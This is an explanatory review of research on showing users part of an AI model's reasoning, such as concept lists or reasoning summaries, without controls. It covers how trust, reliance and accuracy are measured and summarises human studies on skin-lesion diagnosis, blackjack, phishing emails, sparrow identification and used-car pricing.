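# Showing users part of an AI model's reasoning without interactive controls: effects on trust and accuracy

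## What does it mean to show part of a model's reasoning without controls?

Many AI systems give users an answer and some account of how they reached it. An image classifier may list the features it detected, and a language model may show a summary of the text it produced while working on a question. Users can read the account, but in most products they cannot test it or change it. Researchers in explainable AI study how to make models' decisions understandable to people. They ask whether these displays lead users to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, and whether users make better decisions as a result.

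A display-only explanation shows users part of a model's reasoning but gives them no way to test, correct or change it. For example, a program that names the bird in a photograph could output only the species, or it could also display "red wing, short beak" above the name. If a birdwatcher sees that the bird has a long beak, she has a reason to doubt the species, but all she can do is reject the answer. An interactive control would let her change "short beak" to "long beak" and have the program work out the species again from the corrected list.

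### Forms of partial reasoning

Partial reasoning is any incomplete account of how a model reached an output. Intermediate judgements are conclusions the model draws on the way to its final one, such as "red wing" and "short beak" when it identifies a bird. Input highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the output, for example with a coloured patch over the bird's shoulder or lines under a few words in a film review classed as hostile.

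A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or, by many researchers, the chain of thought. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version that the user sees in place of the trace. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the trace from what they call the reasoning representation, the form in which it is shown to the user. That form may be a plain sequence of steps, or a plan followed by its execution.

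A model can also write an explanation after it has answered. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, distinguish these post-hoc explanations from traces and summaries. A post-hoc explanation cannot have helped produce the answer, although it may correctly describe what did.

Even an uncut reasoning trace shows only part of a model's reasoning, because the text does not record the many calculations the model performs to produce each word.

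An explanation can be incomplete, because it leaves something out, or unsound, because it states something untrue. Suppose the bird program relied on the wing, the beak and the reeds behind the bird, but displayed only the wing and the beak. This explanation is incomplete. A birdwatcher who reads it might not think to ask about the reeds, and will be surprised when the program fails on the same bird on a lawn. Now suppose that beak length made no difference to the species the program chose. An explanation that gives the short beak as a reason is unsound. The birdwatcher who reads it checks the beak, finds it short, and becomes more confident in the answer because of a fact that didn't affect it.

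An explanation has to leave some things out, since a full record of a neural network's arithmetic would be useless to a birdwatcher. That doesn't justify an unsound explanation, which misrepresents how the model reached its decision. Unsoundness is easy to confuse with an error by the model itself. If the program detects a short beak on a long-beaked bird and picks the species on that basis, a display that shows this is a sound account of a bad decision, and it gives the birdwatcher what she needs to catch the mistake.

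A reasoning summary may inaccurately reflect the trace, and the trace may inaccurately reflect the model's computation. Researchers call the degree to which displayed reasoning reflects what determined the output "faithfulness", and they have serious doubts about how faithful language models' traces are.

### What counts as a control

Probing means changing the input and watching how the output changes. For example, a birdwatcher could cover the red wing patch in a photograph and submit it again. If the model still gives the same species, the patch was not essential to the answer, even if the displayed reasoning lists it. Probing doesn't change the model, but it gives the user evidence about whether the displayed reasoning is accurate.

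Intervening means changing a step of the reasoning in a single case, as when a user of a bird-identification program replaces "short beak" with "long beak". This can change the answer in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can name and then computes its answer from them. If a program lists the bird's features but doesn't use that list to identify the species, editing the list would have no effect on the answer.

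Feedback changes the model itself. When the birdwatcher reports that the program got the beak wrong, a training procedure adjusts the model, which then assesses beaks differently in later photographs, including other people's.

These differences affect how to interpret a report that controls "helped". Researchers often measure human task accuracy, the share of final decisions that the user gets right with the model's help. Probing may raise that share by making the user a better judge of the model. Intervening may raise it only because the user supplied a fact the model lacked, without making her any better at spotting its errors. After giving feedback, the user is working with a changed model.

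Some features look like controls but don't let users change individual reasoning steps. A button that expands a summary changes only the display, and a slider for how long the model thinks changes only the amount of reasoning. Chat is harder to classify. Anyone can reword a question to a chatbot and compare the answers, which is a rough form of probing because a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try. The new wording therefore may not have caused the change in the answer.

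### Trust, reliance and being right

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that she can depend on the model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether she accepts or rejects the model's output. Reliance can differ from trust. A birdwatcher in a hurry may accept a species name from a program she thinks is mediocre, and an expert who thinks highly of the same program may overrule it on a bird she knows well. Showing part of a model's reasoning could therefore raise trust scores without changing users' decisions, or change their decisions without raising trust scores.

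Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Overreliance means accepting incorrect outputs. To rely appropriately more often than by chance, users need discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Discrimination is separate from a general readiness to accept outputs.

The user may be judging either model accuracy or output correctness, which are different. If the program names 90 birds in 100 correctly, its model accuracy is 90 percent. Output correctness is whether the program is right about the one photograph in front of the user. She may know the 90 percent figure and still not know whether the program named this bird correctly.

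If a study doesn't separate users' readiness to accept outputs from their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones, the same display can look like a success or a failure depending on how often the model is right. In an invented example, users accept 70 percent of outputs without a display and 85 percent with one, and in both cases they accept right and wrong outputs at the same rate. The display has made them readier to accept outputs but no better at judging them. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the share of outputs that users handle properly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one, rises from 66 to 78 percent. If the model is right half the time, the share stays at 50 percent, and if it is right 30 percent of the time, the share falls from 42 to 36 percent.

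Researchers vary either a model's overall accuracy or the correctness of its individual outputs, depending on which decision they are studying. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs needs to know which is more accurate overall, so an experiment on that decision gives some participants a good model and others a poor one. A doctor reading a single scan needs to know whether the program is right about that scan, so an experiment on her decision mixes right and wrong outputs from one model.

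Palod and colleagues made half the answers in their study wrong to avoid a problem like the one in the invented example. When a model is nearly perfect, users who accept every answer are right most of the time, so every kind of explanation appears to work. To compare six formats of reasoning, Lim and colleagues kept only problems on which all six led to the correct answer, so that people couldn't prefer a format merely because it was right more often. They also planted errors at known places in otherwise correct reasoning to test whether people notice mistakes. These designs are less realistic. A model that gets half its answers wrong is unlike the products most people use, and a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one the model makes on its own.

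### Why the question matters

Companies present displayed reasoning as a way to check answers. In its help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, Anthropic tells users of its Claude app that reviewing the reasoning summary can be "valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". In its guide *Gemini thinking*, Google advises developers to analyse summaries to understand failures.

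Showing reasoning that the model has already produced takes less work than building controls over it, so the display is an easy safeguard to provide if it helps people catch more errors. But if reading the reasoning mainly makes people more willing to accept the answer, the display does harm where they most need protection, such as on medical or legal questions they can't settle for themselves.

### What companies show in late 2026

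When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed users the model's raw thinking. In its announcement, *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic listed trust first among the benefits, reasoning that people who can watch the model think will find its answers easier to understand and check. It also warned that it did not know whether the text truly represented what went on in the model, and that attackers might study the text to find ways around the model's safeguards. It called the display a research preview.

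Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current guide for developers, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. A separate model now summarizes the reasoning, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. For the newer models, the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, omits even the summary unless developers request it. A request for the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer may be refused. In the Claude app, users can expand a "Thinking" section to read the summary, which occasionally breaks off where Anthropic's safety systems have flagged the content as risky. They can choose the model, the level of effort and, for some models, whether it thinks at all.

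OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its API never returns the raw reasoning and returns a summary only on request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the capital of France. According to the summary, the model considered adding a hint of the city's charm but decided to answer directly, which it did in one sentence. A reader cannot tell what else the raw reasoning contained. Developers can steer the model by sending further instructions while a response is running, but they cannot see the raw reasoning or edit a step in it. For the public, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider for how much the model thinks and mentions no way to correct its reasoning.

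Google returns only the final output by default, but developers can turn on "thought summaries", according to its guide, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An earlier version of Google's *Gemini thinking* defines these as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. Customers pay for the full thoughts even though Google returns at most a summary.

All three companies can also give developers an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which lets the model continue that reasoning later in a conversation. Developers cannot read the copy or use it to intervene, and Anthropic ignores any text they write in the field left empty in place of a summary.

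The reasons companies give for withholding the trace mostly concern misuse. Anthropic writes that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI explained its thinking most fully for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers who run gpt-oss can read the raw trace, but OpenAI tells them in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) not to show it to end users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful material, and adds that ChatGPT works in a similar way. None of these reasons concerns whether a summary helps people judge an answer.

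Chinese developers of open-weight models show more of the reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents an API that returns the chain of thought alongside the answer, with thinking on by default. In a sample conversation about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the model writes in its chain of thought that it needs the date before it can look up the forecast, then does both in that order. Moonshot AI also returns the reasoning of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in a separate field from the answer, and does not describe it as a summary.

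Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can rewrite a line of the trace and let the model continue from there. This is a true intervention in the model's reasoning, but it requires programming skill. A person who types a question into an app built on the same model sees whatever the app's developer chose to display.

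## When is a user's trust in a model appropriate, and how is it measured?

Users may rate an app as more trustworthy after a company adds a reasoning summary to it. Whether this added trust is appropriate depends on how good the model is and why the ratings rose.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust in terms of risk. A person trusts a model when she believes it will keep to some "contract", such as naming birds correctly, and accepts the risk of losing something if it doesn't. The model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

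Their example is a polished interface. Teams with large budgets tend to build both good models and good interfaces, so people who trust a program with a polished interface are often right to use it. But if they trust it because of the interface, they would still trust it after someone replaced the model with a worse one. Their trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is good. Fluent reasoning summaries could also create unwarranted trust if they read equally well whether the model's answers are right or wrong.

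Distrust can also be warranted. If a model can't do its job, users ought to distrust it for that reason, so a display that lowers their trust in a bad model helps them. A rise in trust is therefore not by itself a success.

To apply this definition, researchers measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. This test measures how much trust responds to the model's quality, but it is little help in judging whether users trust the model too much or too little. For example, a user might rate her trust in a program 6.5 out of 7 when it is 90 percent accurate and 6 out of 7 when it is 40 percent accurate. Her trust responds to the program's quality, but she still trusts the worse version far too much.

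Trust in a single output can be warranted even when the model is poor overall. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time overall, but much more often on one recognisable kind of case. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets the user trust the model on those cases and doubt it on the rest, without changing the model's accuracy.

### Questionnaires

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measured trust by asking people to rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale.

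Such ratings describe the system as a whole, so they can't show whether the user trusted the right outputs. They also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's questionnaire scores and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

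Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires something to lose, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. Researchers usually create a small risk with money. Palod and colleagues, for example, paid participants 25 cents each time they correctly judged an answer.

### Measures of what users do

An invented example shows how the behavioural measures differ. A birdwatcher looks at 100 photographs and decides whether each shows a finch or a sparrow. After each decision she sees a program's answer and may change her own. She and the program agree on 60 photographs, where both are right on 45 and both are wrong on 15, and she keeps her answer on all 60. On 25 photographs only the program is right, and she switches to its answer on 10 of them. On the remaining 15 only she is right, and she switches to the program's answer on 3.

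| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the program, out of all decisions | 73/100 = 73% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the program's answer, out of initial disagreements | 13/40 = 33% |
| Acceptance of correct outputs | correct outputs accepted, out of all correct outputs | 55/70 = 79% |
| Acceptance of incorrect outputs | incorrect outputs accepted, out of all incorrect outputs | 18/30 = 60% |
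| Relative AI reliance | switches to a correct output, out of cases where only the program was right | 10/25 = 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | refusals to switch to an incorrect output, out of cases where only the user was right | 12/15 = 80% |
| False trust | incorrect outputs accepted, out of all outputs accepted | 18/73 = 25% |
| Human task accuracy | right final decisions, out of all decisions | 67/100 = 67% |

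*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement and switch fractions, which don't account for whether the model was right. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) show that agreement reveals little about how many of the user's decisions are right. If a model is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and the user accepts 7 of its outputs, she can make anywhere from 4 to 10 right decisions, depending on which outputs she accepts.

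Measuring acceptance of correct and incorrect outputs separately is more informative. But 45 of the 55 correct outputs that the birdwatcher accepted matched what she already thought. Schemmer and colleagues devised relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance to exclude such cases. Both measures count only cases where the user's own answer differs from the model's and she has to choose between them.

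Their own experiment shows why the two measures have to be read together. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing a classifier's verdict. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 percent, a result at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance went from 72 to 69 percent, a difference chance could easily explain. Trust scores barely differed (4.45 without highlights, 4.40 with them), so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

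The people who saw no highlights mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. They kept it about 70 percent of the time when it was wrong, so the 72 percent is doubtful evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it.

Both measures require the user to give an answer before seeing the model's output. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions have no such first step, and that people may stick with a guess once they have made one. The objection is especially strong for chatbots, which people often consult because they have no answer of their own.

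Palod and colleagues measure false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This rate matters to anyone who acts on the answers they accept, but it has two weaknesses as a test of a display. A user can keep it low by accepting almost nothing, as Palod and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If a user accepts 60 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of incorrect ones, her false trust rate is 8 percent with a model that is right 90 percent of the time and 66 percent with one that is right 30 percent of the time. Her judgement is the same in both cases, so false trust rates from studies with different models are not comparable.

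### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

In signal detection theory, whether a user accepts an output depends on how willing she is to accept outputs in general and how well she can tell correct ones from incorrect ones. The theory assumes that each output gives her a weak or strong impression of being right, and that she accepts it when the impression passes her threshold. Correct outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from correct and incorrect outputs overlap. A display could lower her threshold, so that she accepts more outputs of both kinds, or it could reduce this overlap, so that she can tell them apart more easily.

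If the impressions in each set follow bell curves of equal width, researchers can work out both quantities from two acceptance rates. Write *a* for the share of correct outputs that the user accepts and *b* for the share of incorrect outputs that she accepts. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(*a*) − z(*b*)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Thus z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains d′ as the distance between the centres of the two curves. At zero, the user can't tell right from wrong at all. The threshold is −½[z(*a*) + z(*b*)], and a lower value means a greater readiness to accept.

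If a display raises a user's *a* from 0.6 to 0.7 and her *b* from 0.5 to 0.6, her d′ hardly changes, from 0.25 to 0.27, while her threshold drops from −0.13 to −0.39. She follows the model more often but is hardly better at judging when she should. Applied to the average switching rates in the hotel-review experiment, the same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them. That would be an improvement in discrimination, but discrimination would still be very low.

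*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and that they also accept too little advice, given that the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

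When each person sees only a few cases, someone may accept every correct output, and d′ can't be calculated because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total, so that four out of four becomes 0.9. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this remedy to the task of telling AI teammates from human ones. Near the extremes, an equal rise in both rates can also change d′. Moving from *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.5 to *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.6 raises d′ from 1.04 to 1.39, because z rises faster as a rate approaches 1.

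*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for the consequences of errors, which d′ and the threshold do not, by comparing people's payoffs with those of a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It divides the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they shouldn't.

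### When persuasion raises accuracy

In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong output amounts to giving the right answer. A final decision can then be right in two ways. Either the model is right and the user accepts, or the model is wrong and the user rejects. If *p* is model accuracy, the first happens in a share *pa* of cases and the second in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), so

human task accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

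Now let a display raise both acceptance rates by the same amount, *d*. The user gains *pd* from accepting more correct outputs and loses (1 − *p*)*d* from accepting more incorrect ones. The difference is

change in accuracy = *pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = *d*(2*p* − 1)

This is positive when the model is right more than half the time and negative when it is right less often. With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, accuracy rises from 0.59 to 0.67 if *p* is 0.9, and falls from 0.53 to 0.49 if *p* is 0.3.

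A display can raise users' accuracy while making them worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a display that raises acceptance of correct outputs by 2 percentage points and acceptance of incorrect outputs by 15 still raises accuracy by 0.3 points, because incorrect outputs are rare. A display that raises acceptance of correct outputs by 5 points and lowers acceptance of incorrect outputs by 5 points raises accuracy by 5 points, whatever the model's accuracy.

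Users can also reach the same accuracy by relying on a model in different ways. If a model is right on 7 of 10 cases, a user gets 8 right by accepting everything except one wrong output, or by rejecting all three wrong outputs and two correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two displays may therefore look equally effective even though one makes people accept more outputs and the other makes them accept fewer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) make the same point about team accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of displayed intermediate judgements.

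If *a* and *b* come from one study and the accuracy comes from a different model, the formula gives only a rough estimate, because acceptance rates depend on how reliable a system seems. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people soon rely too much on highly reliable automation and too little on unreliable automation.

Many tasks have more than two possible answers. A student who rightly rejects a chatbot's solution to a physics problem still has to solve it. Let *h* be the chance that a user finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, and assume that whoever rejects a correct answer ends up with a wrong one. Then

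human task accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*h*

An equal rise of *d* in both acceptance rates now changes accuracy by *d*[*p* − (1 − *p*)*h*], so the break-even point falls from one half to *h*/(1 + *h*). If users find the right answer one time in five, persuasion raises accuracy whenever the model is right in more than one case in six. At *p* = 0.3, the display that lowered accuracy in the yes-or-no task now raises it slightly, from 0.25 to 0.266, because users who reject an answer seldom find a better one. The gain from persuasion is smaller if some users rework the problem and return to the correct answer they had rejected.

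*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a user who either accepts the AI's answer or puts effort into working out her own. She may rationally accept the AI's answer even when her own would more often be right, if the expected gain from working it out is too small to justify the effort. Some overreliance may therefore come from reluctance to make that effort rather than from misplaced trust.

### What a study has to compare

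To claim that a display improved trust in a model as a whole, researchers need four randomly assigned groups: users of a good model and users of a poor one, each with and without the display. The groups without the display are needed because users may notice on their own that the poor model gives silly answers. The display has helped if it widens the gap in trust between the two models and does not leave trust in the poor model too high.

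To test whether the display helps users judge when to trust a single output, researchers need to show the same correct and incorrect outputs with and without it, and report how often users accept each kind. The display improves users' judgment if it widens the gap between how often they accept correct outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones. A higher overall acceptance rate, a higher trust score or a lower false trust rate doesn't establish this.

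To show that a display improves decisions, researchers also need to measure how accurate people are alone and how accurate the model is alone. In the worked example with a 90 percent accurate model, the display raised users' accuracy to 67 percent, but they would have reached 90 percent by accepting every output. The baseline for people working alone is most useful when researchers report it separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Where the model was right, showing people its two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points over working alone. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. An average over all the questions would have shown only a gain of about 10 points.

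If the study also offers interactive controls, it needs a group that sees the same display with the controls disabled. Without that group, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the information on the screen or from users' ability to act on it.

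## What happens when people see a model's intermediate judgements?

Researchers studying displayed reasoning need a model whose answer depends on the reasoning it displays. A concept bottleneck model comes close because it computes its answer only from the concepts it has predicted.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify birds in photographs. The knee model has two stages. One stage takes the x-ray and estimates ten features that radiologists look for, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other takes those ten estimates and computes a grade. If *x* is the input, *g* the stage that predicts the concepts and *f* the stage that turns them into an answer *y*, then

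*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The list of concepts is the bottleneck, because *f* never receives the x-ray itself. To train both stages, developers need examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

An invented example shows what happens when a user replaces a concept. Suppose a program distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by three concepts, each scored from −1 (clearly absent) to 1 (clearly present). It multiplies the scores by weights it learned in training and adds them up:

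total = 2 × striped chest + 1 × white throat − 1.5 × yellow eyebrow

The program answers Savannah sparrow if the weighted total is positive and Le Conte's sparrow if it is negative. For one photograph, it scores the striped chest at −0.6, the white throat at 0.5 and the yellow eyebrow at 0.4. The weighted total is −1.3, so it answers Le Conte's. A birdwatcher can see stripes on the chest, so she sets that concept to 1. The program recalculates the total without processing the photograph again, gets 1.9 and answers Savannah. If she had raised only the white throat to 1, the total would have been −0.8 and the answer would still have been Le Conte's. Correcting a real mistake in the concepts therefore may not change a wrong answer.

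The bottleneck can reduce accuracy. In classifying 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues' models were wrong 20 to 24 percent of the time, depending on how they were trained, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. The knee models did about as well as an ordinary network. Concept scores can also carry extra information about the input. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this leakage makes the concepts harder to interpret and makes changing them less effective.

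### Simulated corrections

Koh and colleagues showed that correcting concepts makes these models much more accurate. In their tests, a program rather than a person made the corrections, replacing the predicted concepts with the true values recorded in the dataset. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird model also improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts.

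Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts never misidentify a concept, and they say more careful human studies are needed. When they trained a knee model to prioritize predicting the grade far above predicting the concepts, inserting the true concepts made its grades slightly worse.

Researchers still run such simulations and call them "human intervention". In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program that is given the correct class adds one concept typical of that class to the model's description of an image. This raises accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often gets wrong. The main test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes its corrections from the dataset's concept labels. Such tests measure how much a model would improve if its user already knew the right concepts. A real user has to notice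 that a concept is wrong, know the right value, and decide whether to accept the new answer.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe the two experiments in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* as the first human studies of concept bottleneck models in a joint task.

Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology took part in one experiment. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. All the participants saw its diagnosis and its clinical concepts and could change any concept with a slider, and half of them also saw input highlights. The seven who used the sliders got 78.6 percent of the diagnoses right on average, compared with 78.0 percent for the five who didn't.

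Doctors' diagnoses matched the model's original one in 66 percent of the 32 photograph viewings where they moved a slider, and in 82 percent of the 88 where they didn't. Since the model was right 70 percent of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped doctors calibrate their trust, and that not using them was associated with over-trust. This conclusion is doubtful because doctors had the most reason to try the sliders when they already doubted a diagnosis. A 70 percent agreement rate also doesn't mean that doctors agreed with the model on the 70 percent of cases it got right.

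In the other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, the first without help. The model processed a picture of the cards, predicted concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and suggested a move. Furby and colleagues counted a move as right if a standard strategy guide recommended it. Half the players had a model that was right 99 percent of the time, and the rest had one that was right 81 percent of the time because the researchers had trained it on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Each half had four groups of 13 players.

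| What the player saw | Right moves, accurate model | Right moves, inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders (player never used sliders) | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders (player used sliders) | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same plus input highlights (never used sliders) | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same plus input highlights (used sliders) | 83.4% | 86.6% |

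Players who saw the concepts made more right moves than players who saw only the suggested move. The difference was 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the inaccurate one. If the concepts had no effect, there would be a 4.2 percent chance of a gain this large across both models together, based on a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test would put that chance at about 8 percent, which is too high for most researchers to accept the gain as a finding.

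Players also agreed with the model more often when they saw its concepts. Agreement rose from 79.8 to 84.5 percent with the accurate model and from 70.4 to 73.9 percent with the inaccurate one. The gap between the two grew from 9.4 to 10.6 points, which chance could easily explain. The concepts seem to have made players more willing to follow either model without helping them much to tell which one was accurate. Players with the accurate model still followed it too little, since accepting every suggestion would have made them right 99 percent of the time.

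The sliders had no clear benefit. Of the 52 players who had them, 23 used them, and only 29 of their 243 changes altered the suggested move. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't, but they chose to use them and may have been more attentive to begin with. With the accurate model, both groups did worse than players who could only read the concepts.

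Human corrections also improved the models' answers less than simulated corrections had. In both experiments, people usually made the concept list more accurate, but only the inaccurate blackjack model's answers improved. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models rely on different concepts to reach the same decision.

The paper also reports that blackjack players agreed with the model on 87 percent of moves where they used the sliders, compared with 77 percent where they didn't. But a move counted as agreement if it matched either the original suggestion or one that appeared after the player moved a slider. Players matched the original suggestion about 77 percent of the time whether or not they used the sliders. The extra agreement came from changes in the model's suggestions, so it is poor evidence that players trusted the model more.

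Mishra and colleagues summarise this research as showing that displayed concepts raised agreement without raising accuracy, and that agreement tracked the model's performance only where people could intervene. The first claim is close to Furby and colleagues' abstract, but it leaves out that blackjack players made more right moves when they saw concepts without sliders. The second claim comes from the dermatology experiment, which can't show what the ability to intervene added because every doctor could intervene.

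### Phishing emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) criticise the blackjack experiment for its small groups and for making people set yes-or-no facts with a continuous slider. Their own two experiments used buttons. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of Savannah and Le Conte's sparrows. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

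Participants were split into four groups, with almost all assigned at random. The first group worked without a model, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw six concepts, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected it and grey if it hadn't. The fourth saw the same boxes and could click them to change a concept and update the answer.

| Group | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
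|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the three groups that had a model are small enough to be due to chance. But these averages combine cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, and the display's effect differed between them.

When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only its answer. When the model was correct, the two groups did about equally well, at roughly 87 percent (calculated from the averages). Seeing the concepts therefore helped people tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, though the result was only just statistically significant.

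The sparrow experiment did not reproduce this result. When the model was right, people who saw concepts were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for those who saw only the answer. When the model was wrong, the figures were roughly 50 percent and 55 percent. People who had no model were right about 69 percent of the time on those same photographs. Chance could explain each of these differences, but their direction suggests that people who saw concepts were more willing to accept the model's answer.

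People who could edit the concepts were fairly good at finding the wrong ones. They changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected sparrow concepts and only 5 percent of the correctly detected ones. For emails, where the concepts were vaguer, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. In both experiments, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

When Bogani and colleagues left out people who had not used the control, accuracy on the sparrow task with editable concepts rose to 86 percent. That was better than the 79 percent for the answer alone, but not detectably better than the 82 percent for read-only concepts. The remaining people had chosen to use the control, so they may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole gain, because leaving out non-users made no comparable difference for emails. They conclude that interactive controls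 can improve decisions if the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls. In the full groups, though, people who could edit concepts did about as well as people who could only read them.

Neither the concepts nor the controls changed overall trust scores detectably in either experiment.

### Used-car prices

Mishra and colleagues tested intermediate judgements that were larger parts of a decision than concepts such as a striped chest. Each judgement was itself a verdict on the question the user had to answer. The researchers showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 used-car listings each and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. All the participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers.

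The language model GPT-5.1 made three assessments of each listing, one from the photographs, one from the specifications, and one from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two. Half of the people in each of these conditions also received a short explanation with every assessment they saw, which made four groups of 60.

GPT-5.1 produced the photo-based, specification-based and combined assessments in separate runs, each time from the original listing. The first two therefore looked like steps towards the combined assessment, but GPT-5.1 did not use them to produce it.

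Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed on half of them. The combined assessment was right on 75 percent of the listings in each half, so agreement was no guide to whether it was right. The table shows how often participants accepted the combined assessment.

| Photo and specification assessments | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted |
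|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden from user | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed, shown to user | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed, hidden from user | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagreed, shown to user | 69.4% | 53.3% |

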